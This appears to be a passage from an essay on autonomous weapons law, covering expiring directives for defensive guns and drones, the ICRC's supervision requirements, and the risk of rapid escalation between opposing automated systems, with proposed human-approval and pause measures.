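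A directive would give up less if it expired after an hour, listed the changes that would cancel it, and named an officer who could amend it. If the ferry left early, that officer could close part of the gun's field of fire. A drone without a communications link could compare its sensor data with the situations in its directive and turn back when they no longer matched. A defensive gun cannot safely stop whenever something unexpected happens, so its directive must also specify what it should do then.

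The ICRC also expects people to judge every possible strike in advance, but it would still require effective supervision afterwards. This supervision answers much of Lieblich and Benvenisti's objection when the supervisor has time to act. For the fastest defensive guns, a directive is probably the best anyone can do.

### When fast systems face each other

A directive is least reliable when the situation depends on the enemy's software, which the people who wrote the directive have probably never seen. Paul Scharre warns that two opposing systems might react to each other so quickly that a small incident becomes a battle before anyone can stop it. Automated trading creates a similar problem in stock markets, but exchanges can halt trading. For most of the trading day, American exchanges will pause trading for 15 minutes if a leading share index falls by 7 per cent. Hostile armed forces have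 no comparable institution that can stop both sides at once.

Suppose a faulty drone fires one missile across a border, and each side's system responds 2 seconds after an attack by firing twice as many missiles as it faced. The two sides fire 1, 2, 4, 8 and then 16 missiles, a total of 31 in 8 seconds. A commander who needs 8 seconds to understand the alarm cannot intervene any sooner. By then he may have no permissible option, because holding fire exposes his troops to the next attack and returning fire will provoke a larger one.

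This example makes escalation unusually fast. If the missiles took 5 minutes to arrive and neither side responded until they hit, both commanders would have time to talk. Armed forces also don't have to program their weapons to retaliate automatically. But opposing swarms of drones that patrol close to each other could react in seconds, and each side might fear losing its whole swarm if it waited.

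The ICRC's bans might not prevent this. Each system could be predictable on its own and attack only objects, yet together they could behave in a way that neither side expected. The ICRC lists interactions with an enemy's weapons as a danger, and its ban on using unpredictable weapons would arguably apply if commanders could not predict how the systems would interact. But commanders might not realise the interaction was unpredictable until the weapons met.

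Armed forces can reduce the risk of escalation by letting guns shoot down missiles automatically but requiring a person's approval to fire back at the launcher. Shooting down a missile carries little risk of escalation because it usually harms nobody on the other side, whereas firing back is more dangerous. One side can adopt this rule without an agreement, though it may lose the chance to destroy a launcher before the next missile.

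Two navies could also agree in peacetime that, after an unexplained shot, neither would attack the other's ships for 10 minutes. Both could keep their defensive guns in automatic mode during the pause to protect their crews while commanders found out what had happened.
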